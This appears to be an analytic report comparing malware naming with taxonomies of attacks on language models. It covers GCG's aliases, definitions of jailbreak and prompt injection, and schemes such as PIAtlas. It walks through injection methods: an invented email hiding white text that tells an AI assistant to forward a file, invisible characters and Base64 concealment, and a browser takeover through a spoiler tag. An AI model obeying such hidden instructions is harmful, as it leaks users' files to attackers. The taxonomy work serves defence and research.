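The evidence for a bias towards easy samples is stronger for tools that work from antivirus labels. ClarAVy gives each name a confidence score, which is lower when antivirus products disagree or few of them detect the file. On MOTIF, about 90 per cent of names with a confidence of at least 70 per cent were right, compared with 64 per cent of all names. Keeping only the files with these high-confidence names would make the collection much more accurately labelled but remove many of the hard cases. Joyce and colleagues warn that the remaining files are likely to be less evasive or better known to antivirus companies. When Bai and colleagues raised the minimum confidence from 0.6 to 0.7, the classifiers' exact-name scores fell because too many rare families had disappeared.

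Leaving out files can also make a labelling tool look better than it is. TagClass, another tool based on Dawid and Skene's method, had an accuracy of about 56 per cent on MOTIF in its developers' test, but they tested only 1,972 of the 3,095 files. They excluded files for which TagClass found no family, and some entire families. Joyce and colleagues ran the published part of TagClass on the whole collection, with plurality voting, and got 37 per cent. They doubt that the change of voting method explains the whole difference.

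### When products make the same mistake

Voting is useful because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five products each have a 30 per cent chance of giving a file the same wrong name. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 16 per cent. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 30 per cent, so the vote is no more accurate than a single product. The same arithmetic applies to panels of judges that score attacks on language models.

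Treating related companies as one voter only partly solves this, because unrelated products can be wrong for the same reason. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) gives an example from programs that steal passwords from Macs. Antivirus products overwhelmingly labelled samples of the Banshee family as AMOS, a different family, apparently because their rules looked for signs of browser password theft, which both families do. AVClass2 repeated the majority's mistake. Attigah and Igbe took the programs apart by hand and found that Banshee had its own code, including a check for whether the computer's language was Russian. They counted 85 mislabelled samples.

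AndroTruth shows how common shared mistakes can be. AVClass2 and ClarAVy both named a family for 7,243 of its samples. Both tools matched the expert reports for 55.71 per cent of these samples, and both gave the same wrong name for 25.38 per cent. So when the tools agreed, they were wrong about 31 per cent of the time.

That agreement is weak evidence in any case, because both tools use the same VirusTotal labels. Some of the conflicts may be disagreements about where one family ends and another begins. For instance, ClarAVy labelled 145 samples of the banking malware Godfather as Cerberus, the older malware from which Godfather descends. Others are harder to explain this way, such as the 379 samples of CarbonSteal that ClarAVy labelled as Zitmo.

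### When the right name is missing

For 577 of the 3,095 MOTIF files, or 18.64 per cent, no antivirus product on VirusTotal gave the right name under any alias. A tool that only combines these products' labels can't name those files correctly, so its highest possible score is 81.36 per cent. ClarAVy scored 64.16 per cent, nearly four-fifths of that maximum.

For another 11.5 per cent of the files, only one product had the right name. Dawid and Skene's method could in principle pick out that name if the product had a good record with the family. AVClass discards any name given by only one product, so its accuracy on MOTIF cannot exceed about 70 per cent.

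Software may be able to name a much smaller share of samples when antivirus companies have studied that kind of malware less. AVClass2 found no family name for 55.27 per cent of the 44,804 Mac samples that Attigah and Igbe collected, partly because its lists omit several families that are active on Macs. *MASCOT* (2025) compiled programs from its collection of malware source code and uploaded them to VirusTotal, but got a family name for only 9.6 per cent, using both AVClass2 and ClarAVy.

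A better voting method would do little for these files. Joyce and colleagues think further progress depends on antivirus companies putting more effort into identifying families, but G DATA's analyst noted that the big product tests do not reward this. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) also concludes that antivirus labels are too inconsistent, and cover new families too poorly, to be a reliable way to classify malware on their own.

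The alternative is to compare the files themselves. Attigah and Igbe computed hashes from the names of the classes and methods in each program's code, which often stay the same when other parts of the file change. Of the 85 Banshee samples that antivirus products had mislabelled, 46 shared one of these hashes. An analyst still has to identify one sample as Banshee, but can then find the others with the same hash without using antivirus labels.

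## How fragmented are the names for attacks on language models?

Individual attacks on language models often have several names, but the categories cause more trouble. A list of aliases could resolve most of the duplicate names, but it would not help with "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", because researchers and standards bodies disagree about which attacks each term covers.

### Counting the names

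The census by Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks covers 932 papers from 2023 to April 2026, taken from a public database of research on language model security. They had Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and list every specific attack it found, with a description, an example and a note of whether the paper presented the attack as new. They told it to leave out defences, broad terms such as "adversarial attacks", and attacks on a model's training. The model found no suitable attack in 69 papers and listed 6,366 mentions of attacks in the other 863.

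Software then standardised the names, merged aliases and removed duplicates, which left 2,521 groups. It merged the aliases using more than 50 clusters of variant names compiled by hand. It also needed rules to keep an attack separate from its category, so that "gradient-based" would not absorb every attack that uses gradients. AVClass has a list of generic terms for much the same reason.

Finally, the researchers sorted the groups into 507 categories of their own. Comparing names was enough to place only about 5 per cent of the groups. Gemini placed the rest using their descriptions, with instructions to go by how an attack works rather than its name.

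Finding the attacks was easier than classifying them. In 13 papers that an expert checked by hand, Gemini listed 76 of the 85 attacks and no false ones. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of a sample of 200 of Gemini's classifications correct. But when two experts separately classified 115 attacks, they chose the same category for only 70 per cent. In 29 of their 34 disagreements, one expert accepted Gemini's category and the other wanted a more specific one from the same branch. Classifications by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched Gemini's for 63 per cent of the 200. The experts and the models all chose from the same categories, so a shared taxonomy would not be enough to make labels consistent.

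### Twenty-nine names for GCG

The attack with the most names is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated method published in 2023. It searches for a string of tokens to add to a request so that the model stops refusing it. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, had 11 names in 259 papers.

Most of the drop from 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups probably comes from papers mentioning the same attack under the same name, so the drop doesn't measure this problem. Suppose each of the 376 papers mentions GCG once. Merging these mentions into one group removes 375 of them, of which 347 repeat a name already on the list and only 28 are extra aliases.

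The paper does not list the 29 names or report how many papers use each one, so it is hard to tell how many of the names could mislead anyone. Some differences are trivial, such as the researchers' own use of both "gcg-attack" and "greedy-coordinate-gradient-gcg-attack" for their GCG category. Another alias they give, "universal adversarial suffix", is more of a problem because it describes the kind of text that GCG produces, and other methods produce it too. The researchers say elsewhere that they count GCG and "adversarial suffix" as separate groups.

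Some names in the census also came from the software rather than the papers, so twenty-nine is best read as an upper limit on the number of confusing names for GCG in these papers. If nearly all of the 376 papers use "GCG" and most of the other names appear once or twice, few readers will have been confused. The researchers have released their records, so somebody could check how often each name appears.

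Different attacks also sometimes share one name. When the researchers reviewed 76 doubtful claims that an attack was new, they found 16 cases in which different methods shared a standardised name. An alias list that treated each pair as one attack would add to the confusion, as it would if it merged the two pieces of ransomware called JesusCrypt.

Sixty of the 507 categories are catch-alls, defined as categories with at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contains 126. The GCG category contains 67, including 27 that papers presented as new. So "GCG" can mean one method with 29 names or a family of 67 related methods, and a reader who sees that a model "resists GCG" may not know which of these methods it was tested against.

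### Forty-four earlier schemes

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels before proposing their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, in October 2026. Many of the 44 sort attacks by different properties, or axes. Some use the route the text takes to reach the model, while others use the attacker's knowledge of the model, the stage of a longer operation or the kind of harm.

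A survey of more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections found no standard set of categories in any of them. Some datasets only mark whether a text is an attack, while others describe the technique in free text. Researchers may therefore be unable to compare the labels in two datasets.

Security companies have added their own schemes. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 named techniques. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) present HiddenLayer's scheme, which they call "yet another standard". They complain that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term, and intend their categories to fit under it in the broader lists that other organisations publish.

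### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

Even prompt injection had two names at first. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) says that his team at the company Preamble found the weakness in 2022 and called it "command injection". Shortly afterwards, the software developer Simon Willison independently introduced "prompt injection", which became the usual name.

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program joins an attacker's text to a trusted database command. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. In that account, prompt injection attacks only applications that join untrusted text to their developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

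Others used "prompt injection" more loosely. In January 2024, Willison (2024) objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In March, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". Schulhoff (2024) says in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had also thought jailbreaking was a subset, until a conversation on X changed his mind.

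NIST revised its taxonomy in March 2025, and the new wording meets most of Willison's objection. Attacks that the system's main user carries out through prompts are now called direct prompting attacks. They include jailbreaks and also direct prompt injections, which must involve a trusted prompt from someone such as the application's designer. But the boundary between the two is still slightly unclear, because NIST defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get around restrictions on a model's output and counts system prompts as one way to impose them. On that reading, a user who makes a translation tool write computer code may have jailbroken it as well as injected a prompt.

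OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, released the 2025 edition of its list for language models in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). McHugh notes that this edition describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, the view that Willison had criticised. The latest edition came out in August 2026. The security company Invicti (2026) reports that it extends prompt injection to cover attacks that combine media such as text and images, and attacks that persist in a system's memory.

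ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection, but they overlap. *LLM Jailbreak* covers any way of making a model ignore its safety behaviour, including changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which requires no prompt. *LLM Prompt Injection* covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways. Its subentry for prompts typed by a user, *Direct*, includes generating harmful content as an example. A typed request that gets a model to produce harmful content therefore fits both entries.

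Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target and an injection by its method. They argue that the two classes overlap and that neither contains the other. An attack can override an application's instructions, the model's safety training, or both. This seems the most useful of the definitions because it lets people record both facts about an attack.

Iyer and colleagues use yet another definition, in which an attack is a prompt injection only if the text arrives through an outside source such as a web page or a file. They classify attempts to override instructions by typing into the model as jailbreaking.

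### One translation tool, several totals

These differences are large enough to change a simple count. Suppose someone has recorded three attacks:

1. A user types text that makes a translation tool write computer code.
2. Someone hides the same text in a web page, and the tool writes the code when it translates the page.
3. A user of a chatbot with no system prompt gets it to write an insulting limerick by asking for it as a villain's speech.

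The totals depend on the definition:

| Definition | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 edition | 3 | 1 |
| MITRE | 3 | 1 |
| NIST, 2025 edition | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Willison | 2 | 1 |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 2 | 1 |
| Iyer and colleagues | 1 | 2 |

MITRE counts the limerick as an injection only if it is harmful enough. The two possible totals for NIST depend on whether "only translate" is the relevant kind of restriction. For OWASP and MITRE, the two columns add up to four because the limerick appears in both.

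The counts in the real census also depend on how the terms are defined. Iyer and colleagues report 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking and 472 of prompt injection, a ratio of about six to one. Under OWASP's 2025 definition, all 3,341 would be prompt injections. The census's jailbreaking section includes 27 categories for hijacking a model's instructions, and much of this would be direct prompt injection under most of the other definitions. Moving only those categories would raise the number of prompt injection categories from 47 to 74.

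Counts of real incidents also depend on how attacks are named. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's contributors ranked prompt injection first in 2026, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. That number depends partly on whether the people who recorded the incidents counted jailbreaks as prompt injection.

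### Which of these a crosswalk could fix

Like malware labels, names for attacks on language models disagree through aliases, differences in granularity and groups that cut across each other.

Most of GCG's 29 names are presumably aliases, as are "command injection" and "prompt injection" in their original senses. A crosswalk can match these aliases if someone first separates the different methods that share a name.

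The catch-all categories reflect differences in how finely schemes divide attacks. If one scheme has a single category for altered images and another divides it into several techniques, a crosswalk can still map those techniques to the broader category. HiddenLayer's scheme should map to OWASP's list in this way. OWASP also maintains its own crosswalk, which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in other security frameworks, according to its *Resources Library*. That is useful to a company that only needs to know which broad risks it has covered.

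The categories "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, but neither contains the other, as the three attacks above show. Iyer and colleagues would group attacks 1 and 3 as jailbreaks and leave attack 2 by itself. Damianakis and Psounis would group attacks 1 and 2 as injections and leave attack 3 by itself. This is a strong inconsistency in Maggi and colleagues' sense, so no crosswalk can resolve it.

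Using one name for different attacks is in one respect worse than using different names for the same malware. Someone who sees "Sunburst" in one report and "Solorigate" in another at least knows there is something to look up, but a reader who sees "jailbreak" in two papers has no reason to suspect that its meaning differs between them.

To measure how common each kind of disagreement is, researchers would need labels from several schemes for the same samples, as Maggi and colleagues had. The collection that Damianakis and Psounis released with PIAtlas would be a good place to start. It combines 444,498 distinct attack texts from twenty datasets and keeps each dataset's own labels, but researchers would still have to label the same texts under several schemes.

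### The same causes as in malware

The number of attacks is growing quickly, as it did with malware. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, 42 papers from the second half of 2023 mention a relevant attack, compared with 259 from just over three months at the start of 2026. The true numbers are higher, because the collection is incomplete. When they checked it against another survey, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers it should have included, though the attacks in the other 18 appeared in papers that cited them.

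Still, these numbers are small by the standards of malware, so volume alone does not explain the confusion over names. CARO's members could agree on names in meetings while there were fewer than 10,000 known malicious programs, and the census found 2,521 groups of attacks. Researchers also have months to choose a name, whereas antivirus analysts often had hours.

Researchers' desire for credit probably explains more of the fragmentation. They benefit from presenting an attack as new, and a new attack needs a name. After correcting false claims, Iyer and colleagues list 1,133 of the 2,521 groups as new contributions by the papers that describe them. They found only five clear cases of researchers presenting an existing attack as new without crediting the original. But they looked closely at only 76 doubtful entries, and they could not detect a false claim unless another paper contradicted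 it.

The wish for credit can also help keep names consistent. Researchers gain citations when others use the name from their original paper, whereas antivirus companies gained nothing when competitors adopted their names for viruses. Most attacks from research therefore have one published account that others can refer to, as software flaws do when they receive a CVE number. This works less well for jailbreaks that people first shared informally online. Of 100 attributions that Iyer and colleagues checked, 14 were wrong, and many of these credited an informal attack to the first academic paper that studied it.

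As with malware, nobody can enforce a name for an attack on a language model. NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary, and Parker and colleagues accept that a taxonomy is only as effective as its adoption. A company that dislikes the existing schemes can publish its own, as several have done.

### What is different about attacks in words

Researchers who study language models can usually read an attack without unpacking any code first, because most prompts are in ordinary language. Antivirus analysts lacked this advantage.

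Analysts can read a prompt and still disagree about its category. McHugh says they cannot agree whether a prompt that gives the model an unrestricted persona is the same kind of attack as white text hidden on a white page in a CV. The persona is a way of persuading the model, and the white text is a way of hiding the attack from people, so the answer depends on which property the taxonomy sorts by. Some attacks, including many of the strings that GCG produces, are also unreadable.

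The other advantage is open publication. CARO could not safely share a collection of working malware, but anyone can download and redistribute the texts that Damianakis and Psounis collected. MITRE also notes that people often publish jailbreak prompts known to work. Researchers who disagree about an attack can usually look at the same text, at least when the attack comes from a paper or a public competition.

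However, whether an attack on a language model works depends on the version of the model, while the platform in a malware name, such as W32, usually stays correct for years. MITRE points out that jailbreak prompts may target particular models and that companies keep updating their models to resist them, so the same prompt may stop working within days. Damianakis and Psounis report that a model's weaknesses depend more on its family and training than on its capability, so how advanced a model is does not reliably predict whether an attack will work on it.

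This makes it unclear which texts to count. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis drew on, about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Counting every submission would therefore include mostly failed attempts, while a count of the successes would apply to the models and system prompts in those competitions and could change with the next update.

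## What should a taxonomy of these attacks classify?

Five schemes from 2026 each sort attacks by a different property: how the attack manipulates the model, how its text is constructed, the context it arrives in, its target and technique together, and the function of each part. None of these is enough for every purpose, so it seems better to record a few basic facts about each attack separately and let people derive the categories they need.

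In an invented example, someone outside a company emails an employee about next week's meetings. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the employee's AI assistant to forward a file to the sender. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the email, it reads the hidden text along with the rest. The sender gives no reason for the instruction, does not pretend that it comes from anyone else and does not tell the assistant to skip the summary.

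### One category or several

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released version 0.7 of its jailbreak taxonomy in February 2026. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) explains the design. The taxonomy sorts prompts by mechanism, meaning how a prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the kind of harm it leads to. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level categories.

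They argue for this rule because when categories overlap, annotators agree less often and results from different organisations become hard to compare. A benchmark based on the taxonomy gives a model a set of harmful requests in plain form, then repeats them with an attack applied. If every attack has only one category, the testers can attribute each rise in harmful answers to one mechanism and explain to an auditor why they chose those attacks.

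One drawback is the taxonomy's narrow scope. It excludes indirect injection, so it has no category for the email. It also excludes attacks that unfold over several messages and those that rely mainly on social engineering.

The rule is also awkward for most attacks, because they combine mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates (attack texts without their specific requests) from thirteen benchmarks. The median template fell into two of PIAtlas's six classes, and only 38 per cent fell into just one. In a sample of 4,000 templates from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant, only 4 per cent fell into just one. If a prompt gives the model a persona and also puts the request in a cipher, an annotator who can choose only one category has to leave the other out, and anyone who later counts attacks in that other category will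 miss this one.

PIAtlas allows several labels for one attack. Damianakis and Psounis arrived at its classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text the attacker could change to make a model comply. They found six parts:

| Class | Part of the text that changes | A typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A direct command |
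| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | A cipher or an unusual language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A persona or a fictional world |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing |

Annotators check for these signs in a fixed order. They decode any disguised text first, so that the other checks apply to the decoded text. Short rules cover common ambiguous cases. For example, a claim to be the user's boss is social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing if it is written as a fake system label. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

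PIAtlas gives the email one class, instruction manipulation, and one technique, "plain command". These labels give very little information about the email. Every injection contains an instruction, so the class applies to 99 per cent of the benchmark templates, and more than a third have no other class. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. The white text counts as delivery, and forwarding the file counts as the goal, so neither appears in the label.

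These exclusions stop the classes from mixing different properties, but they can leave out the cleverest part of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis classify thirteen publicly disclosed attacks and find that in many of them the cleverest part was the delivery. In one, researchers at Brave took over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser with a plain command hidden behind a Reddit spoiler tag. PIAtlas puts it in the same class as a plain command in full view.

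Whether one category per attack is enough probably depends on where the attacks come from. Testers who write their own attacks can build each one around a single mechanism, so they lose little by giving it a single category. People who attack real systems have no reason to limit themselves to one mechanism, so a catalogue of their attacks should allow several labels per attack.

### The text or its context

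Chang, Nikolić and colleagues argue in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) that the text alone may not show whether something is an attack. Their example is a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, the assistant should treat that sentence as part of the content, but if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

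They therefore label an injection together with the user's task and the system that handles it. Their scheme, from November 2026, has nine dimensions with two labels each, which gives 512 possible combinations. The email's labels would be:

| Question | The email | The other label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Is the whole attack in one input? | Single payload | Multiple payloads |
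| Can the user see it? | Hidden | Visible |
| Could a person understand it once exposed? | Directly interpretable | Transformation required |
| Does it wait for a condition? | Unconditional | Conditional |
| Does it change what the assistant retains for later tasks? | No | Yes |
| Is it about the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic | On-topic |
| What does it change? | Which actions the assistant takes | Only the content of an action or answer |
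| Can the assistant still complete the user's task? | Preserved | Disrupted |

The first label is correct only if the company's system treats mail from outside as untrusted. The last three depend on what the employee asked for. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the file to a manager, and the hidden text had replaced the manager's address with the attacker's, all three would change, but the PIAtlas class would stay the same.

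Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if it affects which defences work and no other dimension covers it. For example, defences that limit what untrusted sources can make an assistant do may stop the email, but not an attack that stores a rule in the assistant's memory, because the system may later treat its own memory as trusted.

Labeling attacks in this much detail requires information that annotators often lack. The benchmark AgentDojo, which tests assistants that use tools, does not specify which content the system trusts, so Chang and colleagues had to mark that dimension as unknown. A company could also change an attack's label by changing its trust policy, even if the attack stayed the same. Two labels per dimension can also be coarse. For example, a cipher and a foreign language both count as "transformation required".

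Iyer and colleagues use less context, placing each attack in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. They define each technique by the defence that would stop it. For instance, a model trained to resist social manipulation would stop persuasion, and a model that perfectly separated its instructions from outside data would stop indirect injection. Each cell therefore gives the attacker's aim and the kind of defence that is missing.

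The email belongs in the indirect injection column, but its row is debatable. The assistant takes an action, which suggests hijacking, but the attacker wants to steal information. None of the 507 categories falls in the cell for stealing information by indirect injection, so an annotator who started from the categories would probably choose hijacking. Yet when Iyer and colleagues placed benchmarks in the same grid, they put data theft through injected text in that cell.

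The columns overlap as well. An attack can easily combine indirect injection, which is a route into the model, with persuasion, which is a way of wording the text. If the hidden text claimed to come from the IT department, the email would fit either column. Iyer and colleagues accept that some attacks span several cells and that choosing one cell loses nuance.

McHugh divides an attack into parts by function. His argument is that exploit developers describe a buffer overflow by its components, while analysts usually describe a prompt injection by quoting it. With named parts, testers can vary one at a time, and analysts can link attacks that have no words in common. His component model, from August 2026, has seven parts:

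| Part | Function | In the email |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Harmless-looking content that transports the attack | The text about meetings |
| Delivery vector | How the attack reaches the model | Indirect, by email |
| Concealment | Hides the attack from people, filters or the model's safety training | White text |
| Context-break | Makes the model read what follows as a new instruction | None |
| Privilege escalation | Changes what the model is willing or able to do | Misuse of the assistant's existing permission to send files |
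| Payload | What the attacker wants done | Forward a file |
| Return channel | How the result gets back to the attacker | Email |

McHugh's scheme gives the fullest description of the email itself, though it leaves out the employee's request. Like Iyer and colleagues' grid, it has two plausible places for the attacker's aim, because it has separate payload types for actions and for theft of information. But its records can list several aims in order, so an analyst can enter both.

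McHugh wants labels to follow the attacker's intent, so that three different ways of asking for a customer's record get the same label. This makes attacks easier to compare across attack records, but analysts have to infer the intent. The parts can also overlap, as when a change of language both conceals an instruction and breaks the context.

### What a crosswalk could bridge

Some of the five schemes differ only in names or granularity. McHugh's delivery vector separates direct from indirect injection, and so does a field that Damianakis and Psounis keep alongside the PIAtlas labels, so a crosswalk can translate between the two in either direction. A crosswalk can also translate the PIAtlas technique "encoding" into Chang and colleagues' "transformation required", but not the reverse, because "transformation required" also covers foreign languages.

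The ways the schemes classify hidden text are harder to reconcile. Besides white text, an attacker can use Unicode characters that a model can read but a screen does not show, or Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits.

| Method | PIAtlas | Nine dimensions | Component model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text | No class (delivery) | Hidden, directly interpretable | Concealment |
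| Invisible characters | Obfuscation | Hidden, directly interpretable | Concealment |
| Base64 in plain view | Obfuscation | Visible, transformation required | Concealment |

PIAtlas groups invisible characters with Base64 because both change the characters that reach the model, whereas white text changes only how they look on screen. Chang and colleagues group invisible characters with white text because the user sees neither. Each scheme separates two methods that the other keeps together, which is a strong inconsistency by Maggi and colleagues' definition. A crosswalk that equated "obfuscation" with "hidden" would be wrong for Base64 and white text.

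"Concealment" covers all three, so it does not help by itself. If the analyst also records the method, such as "white text", anyone can work out the right label under all three schemes. The concrete detail is therefore more useful in a shared database than any of the categories.

A crosswalk can't supply information that a scheme never recorded. The label "instruction manipulation", for example, doesn't show that the sender of the email wanted a file. Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes and matched 779 to at least one of its six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the stage of an operation.

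### Do attacks have families?

A malware family is a group of programs descended from shared code. Whether attacks on language models form families in this sense depends on how often people copy and edit existing prompts.

Some attacks on language models certainly share text. Two of the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis collected, SEP and TaskTracker, have 542 templates in common. Each of the 2,000 templates from another, Agent Security Bench, combines one of five standard wrappers with one of 400 tool names. CARO's test for related viruses, which measures how many short strings two programs share, should work well on texts like these. Grouping them would stop people from counting one attack hundreds of times, and a filter that catches one member of a group might catch the rest.

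The argument against grouping attacks into families is that shared wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for two attacks to be related. Two people can easily write the same short command independently. A language model can also reword a long prompt until no distinctive phrase is left, and the original wording can't be recovered from the paraphrase the way original code can be recovered from a packed program.

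Automated attacks are also hard to group into families. The strings that GCG produces come from the same generator but may have no text in common. CARO named a family after a virus kit, VBSWG, but viruses from one kit share code. McHugh's groups of attacks with no words in common are even less like families, because their members need to share only a purpose and a structure.

A clustering test by Damianakis and Psounis gives some idea of how far similar wording reflects a common source. They used software to turn each of the 4,663 benchmark templates into a list of numbers, instructing it to represent the template's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. They sorted the lists into 33 clusters without using the PIAtlas labels, then compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

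The clusters scored 0.51, modestly better than the 0.40 from grouping the templates by benchmark. Without the repetitive templates from Agent Security Bench, the clusters scored 0.37 and the benchmark grouping 0.32.

Two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 48 per cent of the time if they used the same techniques, compared with 9 per cent if they used different ones. Templates from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.2 per cent of the time even when their techniques were the same, compared with 4.8 per cent for pairs chosen at random. The software apparently grouped templates by how a particular benchmark worded a technique, and could not detect the same technique in other benchmarks. Its clusters look more like families of related texts than like PIAtlas classes.

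"Family" is therefore a useful label when there is evidence of copying, such as long shared passages or an author's account of where a prompt came from. The label should be optional, and attacks that work the same way without evidence of copying need a different one, such as "technique".

Malware researchers have already made family names optional in one widely used tool. AVClass gives each file a single family name and discards words such as "adware". Its 2020 successor, AVClass2, turns these words into tags for the type of malware, its behaviour and the properties of the file, alongside tags for the family. It also counts how many antivirus products support each tag. A file can get useful tags even if no product has identified its family. Tags for attacks could work the same way. The email would be tagged "indirect", "white text" and "forwards a file", and would get a family tag only if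 somebody had traced its wording.

### Do people agree on the labels?

A label is not much use if two people who follow the same rules choose different ones. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but some of that agreement may be luck. If two people each call 90 per cent of attacks jailbreaks at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

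`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)`

Chance agreement is estimated from how often each person uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The two experts who classified 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues agreed on 70 per cent of them when using the 507 detailed categories, with a kappa of 0.70. The two figures are almost the same because people rarely agree by chance when there are so many categories. For the 24 cells of the grid, the experts agreed on 86.1 per cent, with a kappa of 0.84, which implies a chance agreement of about 13 per cent.

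The experts chose different cells for 16 attacks. Nine of these disagreements were about the technique and seven about the target. Information disclosure was the hardest area, where they chose different cells for 6 of 15 attacks. On an attack that extracted documents from a retrieval system, they split between hijacking and stealing information, as two people might over the email. Discussion raised overall agreement to 89.6 per cent.

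They also differed in how strictly they judged Gemini's choices. One accepted 92 per cent and the other 72 per cent, so the model's apparent accuracy depends a good deal on who checks it.

For PIAtlas, the first author labelled 300 attack texts without seeing the labels that Claude Opus 5.5 had given them or which dataset each came from. Each text needed a yes-or-no decision for each of six classes, and the author and the model agreed on 97.7 per cent of these 1,800 decisions, with a kappa of 0.95. They agreed on all six classes for 87.3 per cent of the texts, which is about what we would expect if each decision had an independent 97.7 per cent chance of matching. This whole-set figure is close to Iyer and colleagues' 86.1 per cent. The author and the model agreed on the complete set of techniques for only 56 per cent of the texts.

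A few disagreements can also change kappa a lot when nearly every case gets the same label. Instruction manipulation applied to 98 per cent of the 300 texts, and the author and the model disagreed about it only once, for a kappa of 0.92. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.76, with raw agreement still at 99 per cent.

The main weakness of the PIAtlas test is that it involved only one person, who had also helped to design the taxonomy. The test shows that a model can apply the taxonomy's rules much as one of its designers does, but two outsiders might read them differently.

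Chang and colleagues compared several models' labels with human reference labels for 1,049 cases. They left out source trust and assigned two of the other dimensions by fixed rules, so agreement on those two was automatic. Whether an injection is "on-topic" can be hard to judge. In one case, a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, and the injected text asks for a payment to a different account. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, labeled this on-topic because both requests are for payments, but the reference label was off-topic because the two payments have different purposes.

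### What would show that a taxonomy is wrong

PIAtlas has explicit conditions for changing its classes. Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh if a kind of attack met four conditions:

- It works through a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It does not fit as a technique within an existing class.
- It appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
- It needs its own kind of defence.

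They would merge two classes if models turned out to handle both parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class also fit in the other.

They report that none of the 1,488 earlier categories required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had placed 709 of those categories outside the taxonomy's scope. Instruction manipulation also covers any injected instruction that meets none of the other tests, so it is hard to imagine an attack text that would not fit.

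A stricter test would check whether a taxonomy's predictions hold. Iyer and colleagues define their techniques by the defences that would stop them. If training a model to resist persuasion also made it equally resistant to ciphers, then persuasion and obfuscation would not be separate weaknesses, and the grid would need fewer columns. Researchers could test the PIAtlas classes the same way, since Damianakis and Psounis pair each class with a kind of defence.

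Chang and colleagues ran roughly this experiment. They took 40 AgentDojo attacks that GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted and had a model rewrite each one to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at the content of an action or answer. Of the rewritten attacks, 7 succeeded against Luna alone, and between 1 and 8 succeeded when the researchers added one of four defences.

A good score on the original attacks did not guarantee a good score on the new ones. But the experiment can't show which of the three properties mattered, or whether rewriting alone would have lowered the score. Luna had also resisted every original attack, so its score could not have improved. A better design would change one label at a time and compare the results with those from rewrites that changed no labels.

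McHugh cites research in which a different taxonomy improved GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. He says this supports structured labels in general but does not validate the seven parts of his own scheme.

### When the categories change

Any taxonomy of these attacks will need revision. MLCommons plans to review its categories periodically while keeping results comparable over time, and Chang and colleagues expect to need new dimensions for, say, attacks hidden in images or audio. Each label should therefore come with the name and version of the scheme. An attack labeled "prompt injection" under NIST's older taxonomy could be a jailbreak, which the 2025 edition classifies separately.

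Adding even a few categories to a taxonomy can make existing labels out of date. Iyer and colleagues added two of their 507 categories after Gemini had classified the attacks, so Gemini could not have placed any attacks in them. A category may therefore be empty because it was added after the attacks were labelled.

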